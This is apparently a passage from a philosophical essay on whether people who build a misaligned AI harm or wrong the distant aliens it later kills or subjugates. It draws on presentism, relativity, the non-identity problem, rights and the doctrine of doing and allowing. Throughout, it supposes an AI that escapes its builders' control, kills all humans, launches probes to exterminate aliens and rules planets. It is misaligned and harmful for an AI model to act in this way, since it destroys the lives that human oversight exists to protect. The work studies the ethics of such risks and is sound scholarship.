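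Terán doubts that the date of a harm matters in itself. If someone sets a bomb to explode in 200 years and it kills several people, it seems irrelevant that the victims were not alive when the bomber set the timer. A presentist could reply that distance in time weakens our duties to help but not our duties to avoid harm. Some philosophers hold this view about distance in space. But a presentist who says this can no longer dismiss an AI's victims just because they are not yet alive, at least if building the AI counts as harming them.

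Terán also discusses the philosopher Frances Kamm's argument that the morally relevant distance may be between a victim and a threat, rather than between a victim and us. If the same is true of time, no temporal distance separates an AI from victims who are alive when it reaches them.

### What does "now" mean on a distant planet?

Presentists also have to say who is alive now, but under special relativity this has no unique answer for distant places. Observers moving at different velocities disagree about which distant events are happening at the same time, and no experiment can show that one of them is right. At everyday speeds, they disagree by roughly *vd*/*c*², where *v* is the difference in their velocities along the line to the distant place, *d* is the distance to it and *c* is the speed of light.

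Consider a planet 2.5 million light years away, roughly as far as the Andromeda galaxy. Earth moves around the Sun at 30 km/s, or one ten-thousandth of the speed of light. If the planet lies in the plane of Earth's orbit, then at the time of year when Earth is moving towards it, "now" on the planet is about 250 years later than for an observer at rest relative to the Sun. Six months later, when Earth is moving away, it is about 250 years earlier. An alien born between those two dates would already be alive at one time of year and not yet born at another. Even walking towards the planet would make "now" there about four days later.

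*Neither Presentism nor Eternalism* (Rovelli 2019) describes this as an "extended present". Light reaching us today from the planet left it 2.5 million years ago, and light leaving us today will arrive there in 2.5 million years. The five million years on the planet between that departure and that arrival are neither in our past nor in our future, and each moment in them is "now" for some possible observer passing Earth today. In Rovelli's view, there is no fact about whether two events so far apart happen at the same time.

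Relativity mainly threatens metaphysical presentism, the theory that only the present is real. Terán distinguishes this from moral presentism. Someone might believe that the past and future are as real as the present and still think that we owe more to the living. But a moral presentist has to decide which distant aliens are alive now. Wüthrich (2012), in *The fate of presentism in modern physics*, reviews several ways to define a present that extends across space, and a moral presentist could use any of them.

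The simplest option is to let each observer use their own "now". Wüthrich discusses the philosopher Kit Fine's proposal that what exists depends on how the observer is moving. Wüthrich considers it a very serious drawback that two people walking towards each other would then coexist with entirely different distant things. In ethics, it would mean an engineer at her desk and a colleague on an aeroplane could have duties to different aliens. Wilkinson argues in *Aggregation in an infinite, relativistic universe* that judgements about which outcome is better cannot depend on the velocity of the person judging. He is criticising theories that add up value across an infinite universe, but the objection applies equally well here.

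The philosopher Arthur Prior suggested instead that there might be a real, universal "now" that physicists could never detect. Wüthrich objects to positing something that is undetectable even in principle. Such a "now" would also be of little use to a moral presentist, since nobody could ever find out which distant aliens it included.

A presentist could also define the present using light, because all observers agree about which events a light signal can connect. One version counts whatever we can see happening now as present. But on the planet near Andromeda, that would mean aliens who lived 2.5 million years ago, and our actions can reach them only if they are still alive millions of years later. Another version adds whoever will be there when a signal sent today arrives. Wüthrich finds this odd, because two events in Andromeda some four million years apart would then both be present to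 us.

*Moral relativity*, a forum post that appears to be a joke, reaches a similar result. It supposes that people who discount the future should measure it by "proper time", which is the same for all observers. For an event *t* years from now and *d* light years away, the proper time is √(*t*² − *d*²) years. This is zero for any event that a light signal sent today would just reach, so aliens there would have full moral weight, however far in the future they live. For an AI that travels a million light years at 99% of the speed of light, the proper time between launch and arrival is about 142,000 years, though the journey takes 1.01 million years by our clocks. Few presentists would welcome a rule that makes some aliens in the distant future as important as people alive today.

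The best candidate for a universal "now" comes from cosmology. The standard models treat the universe as the same everywhere on the largest scales. A universe like that divides naturally into successive moments of "cosmic time", which cosmologists count from the Big Bang. Observers can tell that their motion matches cosmic time if the radiation left over from the early universe appears equally hot in every direction, as *Neo-Lorentzian Relativity and the Beginning of the Universe* (2021) explains. The Sun moves at about 370 km/s relative to that radiation, so for a presentist, switching from the Sun's "now" to cosmic time could shift "now" on the planet near Andromeda by up to about 3,000 years.

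Cosmic time would let everyone agree about who is alive, but matter in the real universe is unevenly distributed. Wüthrich cites the logician Kurt Gödel's objection that an exact definition of cosmic time would require an arbitrary choice of the scale over which to average that matter. Rovelli adds that two galaxies can meet when their clocks show different times since the Big Bang. *Present time* (2014) dismisses cosmic time's division into moments as a computational device. *The philosophy of causal set theory* (2023) accepts that cosmic time could provide an objective present, but finds it unclear what the average distribution of matter has to do with the intuitions that make people presentists.

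These objections are less serious in ethics than in metaphysics, because a moral presentist might settle for a convention, as the law does when it sets an age of adulthood. But it would still be strange if an alien's entire moral weight depended on how someone chose to average the matter in the universe.

The problem is also smaller in practice than it looks. Rovelli points out that people can distinguish moments about a tenth of a second apart, and that light travels 30,000 km in that time, more than twice the width of the Earth. Everyone on Earth therefore shares a "now" for ordinary purposes. For ethical purposes, "now" can be much less precise than that. On a planet 59 light years away, the limit for short-lived aliens in the earlier calculation, Earth's orbital motion shifts "now" by only about two days either way. The 250-year shift arises at distances where only aliens who live for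 millions of years could matter to a presentist. If they live for three million years and their births are evenly spread, the uncertainty affects about one in 6,000 of them.

A presentist who wanted to avoid choosing between observers could count every alien who is alive now for some possible observer. This proposal does not appear in any source. Among the aliens that something leaving Earth from now on could reach, it would count exactly those born before light leaving Earth today reaches them. Necessitarians count the same aliens for a different reason.

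### Aliens who will live whatever we do

Carl Shulman, a researcher who writes about the long-term future, argued in 2019 that there may be far more necessary beings than necessitarians suppose. Because of the non-identity problem, few necessary beings on Earth are still to be born. The philosopher Michael Plant had used this point to argue for helping creatures who are already alive and will live for some time, such as humans and dogs.

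Shulman replied that distant planets are different because, as far as we know, no influence can travel faster than light. If a planet is a million light years away, our choices now cannot affect who is born there for the next million years. All the aliens born in that time are therefore necessary beings, even though most are not alive today. Wilkinson relies on the same physics when he assumes that the outcomes open to a person differ only in that person's causal future, the region a light signal from them could reach.

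These aliens also make presentism harder to defend. Terán remarks that if the same individual would exist in every possible future, it would be natural to care how our actions affected them, whether or not they existed yet. We can rarely be sure of this for future people on Earth, but it is true of every alien born before our light arrives.

Shulman pictured our influence as a sphere that grows at the speed of light. When its surface reaches a planet, the planet stops producing new necessary beings, and those already living there begin to die out. He estimated that after billions of years, the surface might have reached hundreds of billions of stars within the previous century or so. If even a small share of alien civilisations had greatly extended their lives, vast numbers of necessary beings could survive for centuries or much longer, which would give messages or settlers from Earth time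 to reach them.

He concluded that a necessitarian could have an enormously important reason to shape our civilisation so that it benefits these aliens. Future humans would matter to her mainly as a means to that end. His argument was about benefits, but anyone who counts as a possible beneficiary must also count as a possible victim of an AI that kills. He expected most of the beings we eventually affect to be contingent, so even on this argument the stakes are lower than on the total view. He acknowledged that nobody knows whether aliens exist or how many of them extend their lives.

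The argument assumes that when our light reaches distant aliens, or soon afterwards, our influence begins to change who is born there. Shulman said this depends on whether the radiation from our everyday activities is enough to disturb chaotic processes so far away. In a chaotic process, such as the weather, a tiny difference can grow until it changes large events.

A rough estimate, which is not part of Shulman's argument, shows how tiny the first difference would be. Humanity uses roughly 20 terawatts of power, and nearly all of it ends up as heat that Earth radiates into space. If this heat left as infrared light with a wavelength of 10 micrometres, an Earth-sized planet a million light years away would receive about 100 photons of it per second. If our decision about an AI changed a millionth of that radiation, the difference would be about one photon every two or three hours.

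A single photon might eventually change the weather on the planet, but it is hard to say how long it would take to change who is born. If it takes 500 years, everyone born in the first 500 years after our light arrives is still a necessary being. If the disturbance doesn't change who is born before the AI arrives, every alien the AI finds is a necessary being. Someone who doubts that such small disturbances matter should therefore expect more of the AI's victims to be necessary beings.

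### The gap between first light and the AI's arrival

Suppose that first light does start to change who is born. An alien whom the AI finds alive is then sure to be a necessary being only if it was born before first light. Light that leaves Earth at the moment of our choice arrives after *D* years, and the AI arrives after *T* + *D*/*b* years. The gap between them is

*T* + *D*(1/*b* − 1)

years. For a hostile signal, *b* is 1 and the gap is just *T*, the number of years before someone sends it. The same is true of vacuum decay.

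The last column of this table gives the greatest distance at which the AI could still meet an alien born before first light, assuming that the AI launches in 20 years and the aliens live for 80 years.

| Speed (share of light speed) | Gap at 1,000 light years | Gap at 1,000,000 light years | Farthest 80-year-old born before first light |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | *T* + 1,000 years | *T* + 1,000,000 years | 60 light years |
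| 80% | *T* + 250 years | *T* + 250,000 years | 240 light years |
| 99% | *T* + 10 years | *T* + 10,100 years | 5,940 light years |
| 100% (signal) | *T* | *T* | Any distance |

Speed makes a large difference. At 99% of the speed of light, necessitarians count some short-lived victims up to 5,940 light years away, 100 times the presentist's limit. At half the speed of light, they count victims only twice as far away as the presentist does. The formula leaves out the expansion of the universe and any stops along the way, both of which would lengthen the gap.

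Within these distances, necessitarians count only the older victims. The gap in the opening example is 30 years, so if the planet has equal numbers of inhabitants at every age up to 80, five in eight were born before first light. The rest may owe their existence to our choice.

Most alien animals would probably fail this test. Even if a signal were sent after 20 years, animals with five-year lifespans that were born before first light would be dead when it arrived. Alien animals may be the most numerous of the defenceless victims, but on these assumptions necessitarianism does not guarantee that they count.

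At greater distances, only very long-lived aliens are sure to count as existing people, and many of those may be able to defend themselves. The most likely victims are aliens who have learned to extend their lives but have never spread beyond their own star. They could live through a gap of 10,000 years and still be unable to resist an AI that had already taken over other star systems.

Who counts as a necessary being also depends on which decision we are considering. If someone could still stop the AI on the day of its launch, *T* would be zero for that decision, and the gap at 1,000 light years would shrink from 30 years to 10. An alien born 10 years after today's light reaches its planet might be contingent relative to our decision today, but it would be necessary relative to a decision made in 20 years, because the light from that later decision would not yet have reached the planet when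 the alien was born.

### Aliens who exist only if we build the AI

Actualists can ignore the gap. If we build the AI, everyone alive when it arrives actually exists, so their welfare counts in full. This includes those who would never have been born if we had chosen differently. But if we don't build the AI, different aliens may be born instead, and actualism gives no weight to the would-be victims, who never exist. Which beings matter therefore depends on the choice we want the theory to help us make.

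The problem is clearest in the version Thornley calls strong actualism, which judges every option by the welfare of the people who exist given what we actually do. He imagines that there will be no future generations unless he scratches his finger, which would hurt slightly. If he scratches it, those generations exist, and he is required to scratch it because of their happiness. If he doesn't, they never exist, and he isn't required to scratch it.

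An AI could produce the same pattern on a vast scale. Suppose it kills all 8 billion humans, who each lose 40 years of life, or 320 billion years in total. It later kills a trillion aliens, all born after first light, who have each had 40 good years. All these aliens exist if we build the AI, but not otherwise. A strong actualist who adds up welfare and treats never existing as zero welfare would find that building the AI gave the aliens 40 trillion good years, far more than the humans lost. She would have to conclude that we were required to build it.

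If we don't build the AI, those trillion aliens never exist. The living humans keep their 320 billion years, other aliens live out their lives, and strong actualism implies that we were required not to build it. Once we have chosen either option, the theory implies that we chose correctly. Thornley notes that a requirement like this lacks its usual force while we are still deciding.

Under weak actualism, we evaluate each option by considering the people who would exist if we took it, so the evaluation doesn't depend on which option we actually take. On the same assumptions, though, both options would be permissible.

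An actualist can avoid these results by denying that existence was a benefit to the trillion aliens, as many person-affecting theorists would. But if never existing would have been no worse for them, it is hard to see how it could have been better for them either. Their deaths count, yet it is unclear what they lost through our choice. The alien born in 980 years does not raise this difficulty, because it would have existed in either case and loses the last 30 years of its life to the AI.

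## Can we harm aliens whose birth our own choice affected?

Suppose that humans build a misaligned AI today and that there is an inhabited planet 2,000 light years away. In 20 years the AI launches a probe at 99% of the speed of light, which reaches the planet about 2,040 years from now. Light leaving Earth today reaches the planet in 2,000 years, and an alien called A is born there ten years later. A is 30 when the probe arrives and kills everyone, and would otherwise have lived to 80. If humans had never built the AI, the light from Earth would have been slightly different, and we can suppose that another alien, B, would have been born in A's place and lived to 80.

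The attack plainly costs A 50 years of life. It is less plain that the decision to build the AI costs A anything.

### Which act makes A worse off?

On a common account of harm, an act harms someone only if that person would have been better off without it. MacAskill and Mogensen (2019) point out in *The Paralysis Argument* that the victim must then be a necessary being relative to that act, meaning someone who would exist whether or not it was performed. A is necessary relative to some of the acts that lead to the killing but not to all of them.

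| Act | A's life if it happens | A's life if it doesn't | Is A worse off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans build the AI | 30 years | None (B lives 80 years) | No |
| The AI launches the probe | 30 years | 80 years | Yes, by 50 years |
| The probe attacks | 30 years | 80 years | Yes, by 50 years |

A is already ten years old when light from the launch arrives, so the launch makes A worse off. The AI therefore harms A even on the comparative account. It could not excuse itself by saying that A would never have lived without it, just as a mother who kills her adult son cannot defend herself by saying that she gave him life.

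By contrast, if the builders lose control of the AI once it is running, they never have an option in which A lives to 80. They can only give A a life of 30 years or no life at all. B has no complaint against them either, since B never exists if they build the AI.

The position of aliens whose birth our choice affected resembles one that the philosopher Derek Parfit described in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* sets out a case in which a community chooses to use up its natural resources. People live slightly better for two centuries, and after that life is much worse. But the choice also changes who has children and when, so the people living in that worse future would not have existed if the community had conserved its resources. If their lives are worth living, the choice has made none of them worse off.

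Applied to A, the problem is that three plausible claims lead to an implausible conclusion:

1. A choice is wrong only if it is bad for someone who exists or will exist.
2. A choice is bad for someone only if it makes that person worse off than they would otherwise have been.
3. Building the AI does not make A worse off, because the alternative for A was never to exist.

If all three are true, A's death gives the builders no reason to refrain from building the AI, but the deaths of A's older neighbours do give them one. Anyone over 40 when the probe arrives was born before light from the decision could have any effect, and would have lived on if humans had not built the AI. The builders would therefore have made a 41-year-old worse off but not a 30-year-old, even though the same probe killed both at the same moment.

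Parfit gave up the first claim and proposed an impersonal principle, Principle Q, on which it is worse if the people who live are worse off than those who would have lived instead. Principle Q counts against building the AI, since A has only 30 years and B would have had 80. The wide person-affecting theories described earlier lead to the same conclusion because they treat A and B as counterparts.

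This explains why the builders shouldn't build the AI, but the explanation doesn't involve A. *Whose Problem Is Non-Identity?* raises this objection to theories that judge acts by their outcomes, arguing that they can often explain why the act was wrong but not how it wronged its apparent victims. Woollard, in *Have We Solved the Non-Identity Problem?*, adds that Principle Q doesn't distinguish between polluting the planet and failing to prevent a volcanic eruption that would do the same damage. By the same reasoning, the principle would give us equally strong reasons not to build the AI and to stop a natural disaster that would cut alien lives just as short. A consequentialist can accept that, but a deontologist will want an explanation of how building the AI wrongs A.

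### Does A have a right that the builders violate?

The philosopher James Woodward argued in 1986 that someone can violate a person's rights without leaving that person worse off overall. One of his examples is a ticket agent who refuses to sell Smith a seat on a plane because of Smith's race. The plane then crashes and kills everyone on board. The refusal saves Smith's life but still violates Smith's right against racial discrimination.

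Woodward said that future people have a right against any policy that others know will kill or injure them, unless it has a weighty justification or no safer alternative. If A has this right, it doesn't matter that A owes its existence to the policy. But the right covers only what people do knowingly, and the builders of an AI might have no idea that anyone lives on A's planet.

A right of this kind would also cover aliens whom an AI rules but does not kill. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the philosopher Gregory Kavka's case of a couple who accept $50,000 to conceive a child and hand it over at birth as a slave. The child's life is worth living, and the child would not have existed without the contract. Most people still find this outrageous, and it is natural to say that the couple violated the child's right not to be a slave.

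Parfit replied that we may be able to treat people as having waived a right when they are glad of the act that violated it. For example, we assume that an unconscious patient would consent to urgent heart surgery, so the surgeon does no wrong by opening the patient's chest. A would presumably be glad to have lived for 30 years. But the surgeon has to cut to save the patient, whereas A gains nothing from being killed. Someone defending the builders could point out that they had no way to give A the life without the killing, but this shows only that A would accept both rather than never exist.

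Harman (2004), in *Can We Harm and Benefit in Creating?*, argues that people can still have a complaint about a harm even if they accept it along with the benefits that came with it. She imagines a man whose time in a Nazi concentration camp deepened his understanding so much that his life went better overall, and who does not wish that the Nazis had left him free. The Nazis still wronged him, and she thinks this would be true even if they had foreseen the benefit and imprisoned him for the sake of it.

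Another objection is that appealing to rights may imply that too many acts are wrong. Suppose an enslaved couple with no hope of escape have a child who will also be a slave. If Kavka's couple violate their child's right, these parents seem to do so too, yet it is hard to blame them. The same would be true of aliens who had children under an AI's rule. Some philosophers answer that Kavka's couple exploit their child and the enslaved couple do not. That answer would not show that the builders wrong A, since they gain nothing from A's life or death.

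Woodward's own wording does better because it takes alternatives into account. Enslaved parents have no safer way to have a child, while the builders could choose not to build the AI. Harman thinks it is unnecessarily complex to make the right depend on whether alternatives exist. She also calls Woodward's account of which rights exist ad hoc, because he does not explain why we have some rights and lack others. This second objection is less damaging here than in cases of pollution or inherited disease, because a right not to be killed is about as secure as any right philosophers discuss.

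### Can building the AI harm A without making A worse off?

Harman prefers to give up the second of the three claims. She holds that an act harms a person if it causes pain, early death, bodily damage or deformity, even if that person would not otherwise have existed. The philosopher Seana Shiffrin had already defended a similar idea. If someone drops a gold bar from the sky as a gift and it hits you on the head, you have been harmed, even though the gold more than makes up for it.

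Harman compares the victim's condition with a healthy life for a member of its species, including a normal lifespan, rather than with what would have happened otherwise. A normal life for A's species lasts 80 years, so death at 30 counts as a harm. An alien with a natural lifespan of five years would suffer the same kind of harm if the probe killed it at two.

Harms of this sort are not always wrong. A surgeon who removes an appendix also causes pain and damage, but does so to prevent something worse. Harman claims that benefits that merely accompany a serious harm don't justify it when another option offers similar benefits without the harm. Not building the AI is such an option, because B would then enjoy a full life and nobody would kill B.

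Harman extends this to choices that change how many people exist. Extra happy lives would not justify a policy that seriously harmed some people, unless the alternative was in some way tragic. This avoids the strong actualist's conclusion that we could be required to build an AI because a trillion of its victims had 40 good years first. She also says that we should consider everyone an act would harm if we performed it, not only those who actually exist. Our reason not to build the AI is then the same whether or not we build it.

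Painless killing is a harder case for Harman's account. If the AI blocked the light of A's star, A might freeze or starve, which are bad conditions whatever the alternative. But if the AI killed A instantly, A would never be in a bad condition. Such a death is bad because A loses the next 50 years, and the builders could never have given A those years. She can reply that 30 years is a short life for A's species, but a critic may doubt that a short good life is a harm when the only alternative was no life.

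Parfit allowed that we sometimes speak of harm where nobody is worse off, but he denied that harm in this sense matters morally. Woollard tests this claim with variations on a shooting. Barney is about to kill Victor, and nobody can stop him. Adam can save Sarah's life, but only by doing something that will kill Victor first. Woollard agrees with Parfit that Adam may do it. But Adam may not kill Victor to spare Sarah a scraped knee, so the harm to Victor must matter morally. If Victor were not already in danger, it would be wrong for Adam to kill him even to save Sarah and another person. Woollard concludes that harm that leaves nobody worse off still gives us a reason not to act, but benefits to others can override that reason much more easily than when the harm leaves someone worse off.

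If she is right, the builders have a weaker reason to protect A than to protect A's older neighbours. An AI that killed everyone on Earth would bring no lasting benefits to weigh against either reason. But people who build an AI usually hope it will turn out well and perhaps cure diseases that are killing people now. Those hoped-for benefits would justify a risk to A more easily than the same risk to the neighbours.

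Woollard does not discuss one difference between Victor and A. Victor dies whatever Adam does, so Adam would not prevent a killing by holding back. But if the builders hold back, no one on A's planet is killed, and B lives to 80. Her test may therefore understate the reason to protect A.

### Lives of subjugation

An AI might rule a planet for so long that almost everyone it harmed would be a contingent being. Suppose that 10 billion aliens live on a planet at any time, each for 80 years, and that an AI rules them for a million years. About 125 trillion aliens would live and die under its rule, and all but the first generation or so might owe their existence to our choice.

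If those lives were so bad that it would be better never to live them, causing them would be wrong on almost any view. The comparative account would count causing them as a harm, provided that we can compare a terrible life with no life. Asymmetric person-affecting theories would too, because the lives are miserable. A few philosophers disagree, including David Heyd, who denies that such comparisons make sense and accepts that creating a person cannot harm that person, however terrible the life.

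But life under subjugation might not be that bad. An AI that is indifferent to aliens has no obvious reason to make them miserable. If it only destroyed their advanced computers and spacecraft, they could still have friends, families and work they enjoyed. Such lives would be worth living, so anyone who objected to the AI's rule for their sake would have to say that it violated their rights or harmed them in a non-comparative sense, as with Kavka's slave child.

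### Weaker rights for people who do not exist yet

In *Intergenerational Moral Inequality and the Long-Term Future*, Floris (2026) defends a deontological view that falls between ignoring future people and treating them as our equals. He imagines that we can either protect people who will live in two thousand years from the worst effects of climate change or spend the money on trivial benefits for ourselves. He argues that if we choose the trivial benefits, we wrong those people when we make that choice, even if a later generation repairs the damage before they are born.

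In his view, they can already have rights against us because they are "expected persons", who are sufficiently likely to exist. He compares them to the dead, whose wishes can bind us although they no longer exist. He responds to the non-identity problem with the philosopher Rahul Kumar's suggestion that what we owe someone depends on what kind of being they are, not which individual they turn out to be.

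Floris thinks these rights are less stringent than ours. He argues that being an expected person matters only because being a person matters, much as a chance to educate poor children is valuable only because educating them is. He infers that people alive now have higher moral status, and that their claims come first when the interests are equally serious. But a serious interest of a future person can outweigh a minor interest of ours, just as someone who ranks humans above animals can think it worse to cause an animal great pain than to cause a human a little. Floris therefore still considers respecting future people's rights "a key moral priority of our time".

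Much of this applies to A, who will be born about as far in the future as the people in his example. If it doesn't matter which individual holds the right, it doesn't matter that B would otherwise have been born instead of A. A would then have the same standing as a neighbour born a few decades earlier, since neither is alive today. Both would rank below an alien who is alive today.

The condition that expected persons be sufficiently likely to exist is more of an obstacle. We can be fairly confident that there will be people on Earth in two thousand years if we avoid catastrophe, but any given planet is probably uninhabited. Floris does not say how likely expected persons must be, and he leaves open whether a being's status rises with its probability of existing or is the same for all beings above some threshold. If the threshold is high, the inhabitants of any particular planet might have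 no rights against us until we have evidence that they exist. His argument also concerns persons, so we would have to adapt it to cover alien animals.

If an AI were sure to kill humans as well as aliens, giving aliens weaker rights would make no difference, because everyone's rights would count against building it. Weaker rights would matter if a living person's only hope of a cure was an AI that might later kill A. Each has a life at stake, so Floris's ranking would favour the living person if the AI were as likely to cure them as to kill A.

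### Who is left out?

The table compares A with a neighbour who is 41 when the probe arrives. It does not address whether the builders themselves do the harm.

| View | The neighbour | A |
|---|---|---|
| Strict presentism | Does not count | Does not count |
| Necessitarianism, with comparative harm | Counts | Does not count, unless A's life is miserable and the view is asymmetric |
| Actualism, with comparative harm | Counts | Counts if we build the AI, but loses nothing through that choice |
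| Wide person-affecting theories | Counts | A's shorter life counts against building, because B's would be longer |
| Rights, following Woodward | Has a right against the builders | Has the same right |
| Non-comparative harm, following Harman | Suffers a harm | Suffers a harm, though a less weighty one according to Woollard |
| Expected persons, following Floris | Has a weaker right than a living human, if likely enough to exist | Has the same weaker right |

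MacAskill and Mogensen have the impression that the comparative account appeals mostly to consequentialists and that deontologists tend to doubt it. If so, many deontologists can object to the AI on behalf of everyone it would kill. But necessitarians who accept the comparative account can be sure of objecting only on behalf of those born before our influence arrived. In this example, they are about half the planet's inhabitants, if ages are spread evenly from 0 to 80.

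## Would the builders of such an AI be doing harm or allowing it?

The builders of a misaligned AI would never visit the planets it attacked, and they probably wouldn't have wanted anyone to die. A deontologist who thinks the builders violate the aliens' rights has to show that they kill the aliens, rather than fail to prevent their deaths.

Killing the inhabitants of other galaxies breaks a constraint, unlike leaving those galaxies unused. But if the builders only allow the AI to kill, they owe the aliens no more than we owe to strangers in danger, and many deontologists think that duties of rescue have limits. For example, you may refuse to give up your legs to save a stranger's life, even though you may not kill a stranger to keep your legs.

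### Harming, allowing and benefiting

The doctrine of doing and allowing holds that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it. MacAskill and Mogensen argue that it can't explain everything people believe about constraints. They use a case called Rescue, from the philosopher Philippa Foot. You are driving a jeep to a beach where the incoming tide is about to drown five people. The only path that will get you there in time is narrow and rocky, and a walker on it can't get out of your way. You must either run over the walker or let the five drown.

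Most people think it would be wrong to drive on. The doctrine explains why killing the walker could be worse than letting five people die. But driving on would also save the five, and the doctrine doesn't cover how killing compares with saving. MacAskill and Mogensen therefore follow the philosopher Shelly Kagan in adding the harm-benefit asymmetry, the claim that reasons against harming people are stronger than reasons for benefiting them, even when the harm and benefit are equally large.

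Suppose an AI would cure five dying humans for every alien it later killed. If building it counts as killing the aliens, the builders are in the same position as the driver, and the cures don't justify the deaths. The happy people who might live around distant stars wouldn't justify the deaths either, since creating those people is at most a benefit. A deontologist who allows exceptions to constraints might permit the killing if the benefits were enormous, but saving five people for each alien killed would not be enough.

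It also doesn't count further in the builders' favor that they would provide the cures themselves. In another of MacAskill and Mogensen's cases, you can use a vial of medicine to save one person or leave it for somebody else, who can save five with it. They think you clearly should leave it. If a slower and safer project would deliver the same cures, the builders have just as much reason to let it do so as to deliver them themselves, except that some people would die during the delay.

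### Starting a sequence that kills

Foot thought of doing and allowing as different ways a person can be related to a sequence of events that ends in harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists four such relations in her work. The AI examples in the last column are not hers.

| Relation to the sequence | Foot's classification | Example with an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Initiating: setting it going | Doing harm | A company trains and runs an AI that later kills aliens |
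| Sustaining: keeping it going when it would have stopped | Doing harm | A supplier replaces the failing computers that the AI needs |
| Enabling: removing a barrier that would have stopped it | Allowing harm | An outsider switches off the safeguards that confine the AI |
| Forbearing to prevent: leaving it to continue | Allowing harm | An outsider who could shut down the AI leaves it running |

On Foot's account, the builders do harm, because nothing threatened the aliens until the builders made the AI. But *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I* argues that whether the threat existed before the person acted can't settle the question by itself. If you drive past someone trapped on a hillside, you allow their death whether the boulder that kills them starts rolling before or after you pass. The threat must be suitably independent of you for you to count as allowing the harm, and Foot never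 fully explained what that means. The AI is unlikely to count as independent on any explanation, since its builders gave it both its existence and, through training, its aims.

Woollard, in *The New Trolley Problem*, uses a more detailed test from her earlier work. A poisonous snake has bitten Bob, who will die unless he reaches a hospital. In one version, a boulder blocks his road, and he can clear the way only by pushing it down a slope, where it will crush Victor, who is trapped. In the other, the boulder is already rolling towards Victor, and Bob could stop it with his car but would then reach the hospital too late. Bob does harm if he pushes the boulder and allows harm if he drives on.

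Woollard explains the difference by the facts that connect Bob with the death. A person does harm when an unbroken chain of "substantial" facts leads from their behaviour to the harm. A fact is usually substantial if it is about something that is the case, such as Bob's pushing the boulder or the boulder's rolling down the hill. When Bob drives on, only the fact that his car is not in the boulder's path connects him to the death. This is a negative fact about something that belongs to him, and it breaks the chain.

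For the AI, the chain would run from the engineers who train and run it, through the launch of its probes, to the machines that attack the planet. The builders would have set a dangerous thing in motion, like a driver who sets off in a car without brakes. They might object that they only failed to add a safeguard, because the aliens die from a negative fact, namely that the AI does not care about them. But the driver kills the pedestrian she hits, even though the missing brakes, also a negative fact, help to explain the death.

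A death from cold is harder to classify. If the AI encloses a star in solar collectors, the inhabitants of the star's planets die because of a negative fact, which is that light does not reach them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Woollard allows a negative fact to be part of the chain when it concerns the absence of a barrier that belongs to the victim. The barrier here is starlight, which keeps a planet from freezing. A species that evolved under a star has a good claim to the light that falls on its planet, and a machine from another galaxy has none, so the chain seems unbroken here too.

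A long and obscure causal chain doesn't help the builders either. MacAskill and Mogensen imagine an illusionist whose enormous box contains a machine with millions of moving parts. Nobody knows how it works, but if you press the button on top, a person in the front row will die. Any one of those parts might fail Woollard's test, yet pressing the button obviously kills someone. A review of Woollard's book, *Fiona Woollard, Doing and Allowing Harm*, also argues that her account seems to miss some clear cases of doing harm. If so, finding a step in the chain that fails her test wouldn't show that the builders merely allowed harm.

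### Creating an agent that then kills

The builders' best defence is that the AI made its own decision. Unlike a rolling boulder, an AI that can outwit humanity chooses what to do. Quinn suggested that the doctrine of doing and allowing should not cover harms that are remote from our actions and more directly traceable to someone else's wrongdoing.

MacAskill and Mogensen think this idea is appealing mostly because of the way we use words. If you say that the cult leader Charles Manson killed many people, a listener may wrongly imagine him holding the knife. But if you say Stalin killed millions, everyone understands that he acted through others. Foot also thought that having someone killed isn't strictly killing them, but seems morally just the same.

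They support this reply with a case called Arms Trader. A brutal dictator offers to buy many weapons from you. You know that she will use them to murder civilians, and that if you refuse, she will buy the same weapons from a less scrupulous dealer. Intuitively, you should refuse, even though your refusal will save nobody. MacAskill and Mogensen think this is because selling the weapons would make you an active party to the murders. This explanation works only if you can do harm through someone else's free choices.

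One objection is that Arms Trader is too easy a case. In a loose sense, almost every act causes almost everything that comes later. A bus driver who leaves a minute late may change which children her passengers have, and one of their descendants may commit a murder. Nobody would say that the driver harmed the victim. When we hold people to account, we normally count an act as a cause of a murder only if it helps to explain the murder or makes murders of that kind more likely. Selling weapons to a dictator helps to explain her murders, but the bus driver's late departure doesn't help to explain the descendant's.

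This is a serious objection to MacAskill and Mogensen's wider argument about the unforeseeable effects of ordinary acts, but it is a much weaker defence for the builders of an AI. If a machine from Earth wiped out a distant civilisation, any reasonable explanation would include the fact that people on Earth had built a powerful machine and failed to align it.

Someone might also say that the arms trader is complicit in the murders without doing the harm. Complicity normally involves knowing what the other person plans to do, so on this view builders who expected their AI to behave well would be less culpable than the trader.

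Competing developers may be tempted by a different excuse, that a rival would have built the same AI if they hadn't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Frances Howard-Snyder's case of Franz, an SS officer who tortures someone to death. If Franz had stayed at home with a sore throat, his friend Hans would have done exactly the same thing at the same time. Franz still kills the victim, and what Hans would have done doesn't make the killing any less wrong. *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I* concludes more generally that people can do harm even when their behaviour makes no difference to whether the harm occurs. The excuse works better on the comparative account of harm, because the aliens would be no worse off than if the rival had built the AI. But as MacAskill and Mogensen point out, anyone who accepts that account will struggle to explain what is wrong with selling weapons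 to the dictator.

In another of their cases, which comes from Kamm, a community is thinking of buying an ambulance with an AI on board. If the ambulance is carrying several patients whom it can save only by running over somebody in the road, the AI will make it impossible to stop. Every member of the community is equally likely to be a patient or a pedestrian, so the ambulance improves everyone's chances of survival. MacAskill and Mogensen nevertheless think the community may not use it, for the same reason that you may not run over the walker in Rescue.

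A critic could reply that the community is using the AI to get away with something a human driver may not do. MacAskill and Mogensen answer that the purchase would still be wrong if the community wanted the ambulance for some other reason, such as its efficiency, or if the law required every vehicle to drive itself. The case shows that people can't escape a constraint by handing the decision to a machine. But the ambulance's buyers know what it will do, whereas a misaligned AI does something its builders tried to prevent.

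Philosophers also disagree about whether such a machine is an agent. Woollard discusses an argument by Talbot and colleagues that machines without consciousness cannot act for reasons, and so have more in common with natural disasters than with people. If that is right, the AI makes no free choice that its builders could blame, and building it is more like setting off a landslide. The philosopher Christian List thinks machines could become morally responsible agents. The AI would then be a wrongdoer itself, but its builders could still be responsible, just as someone who sells weapons to a dictator can be.

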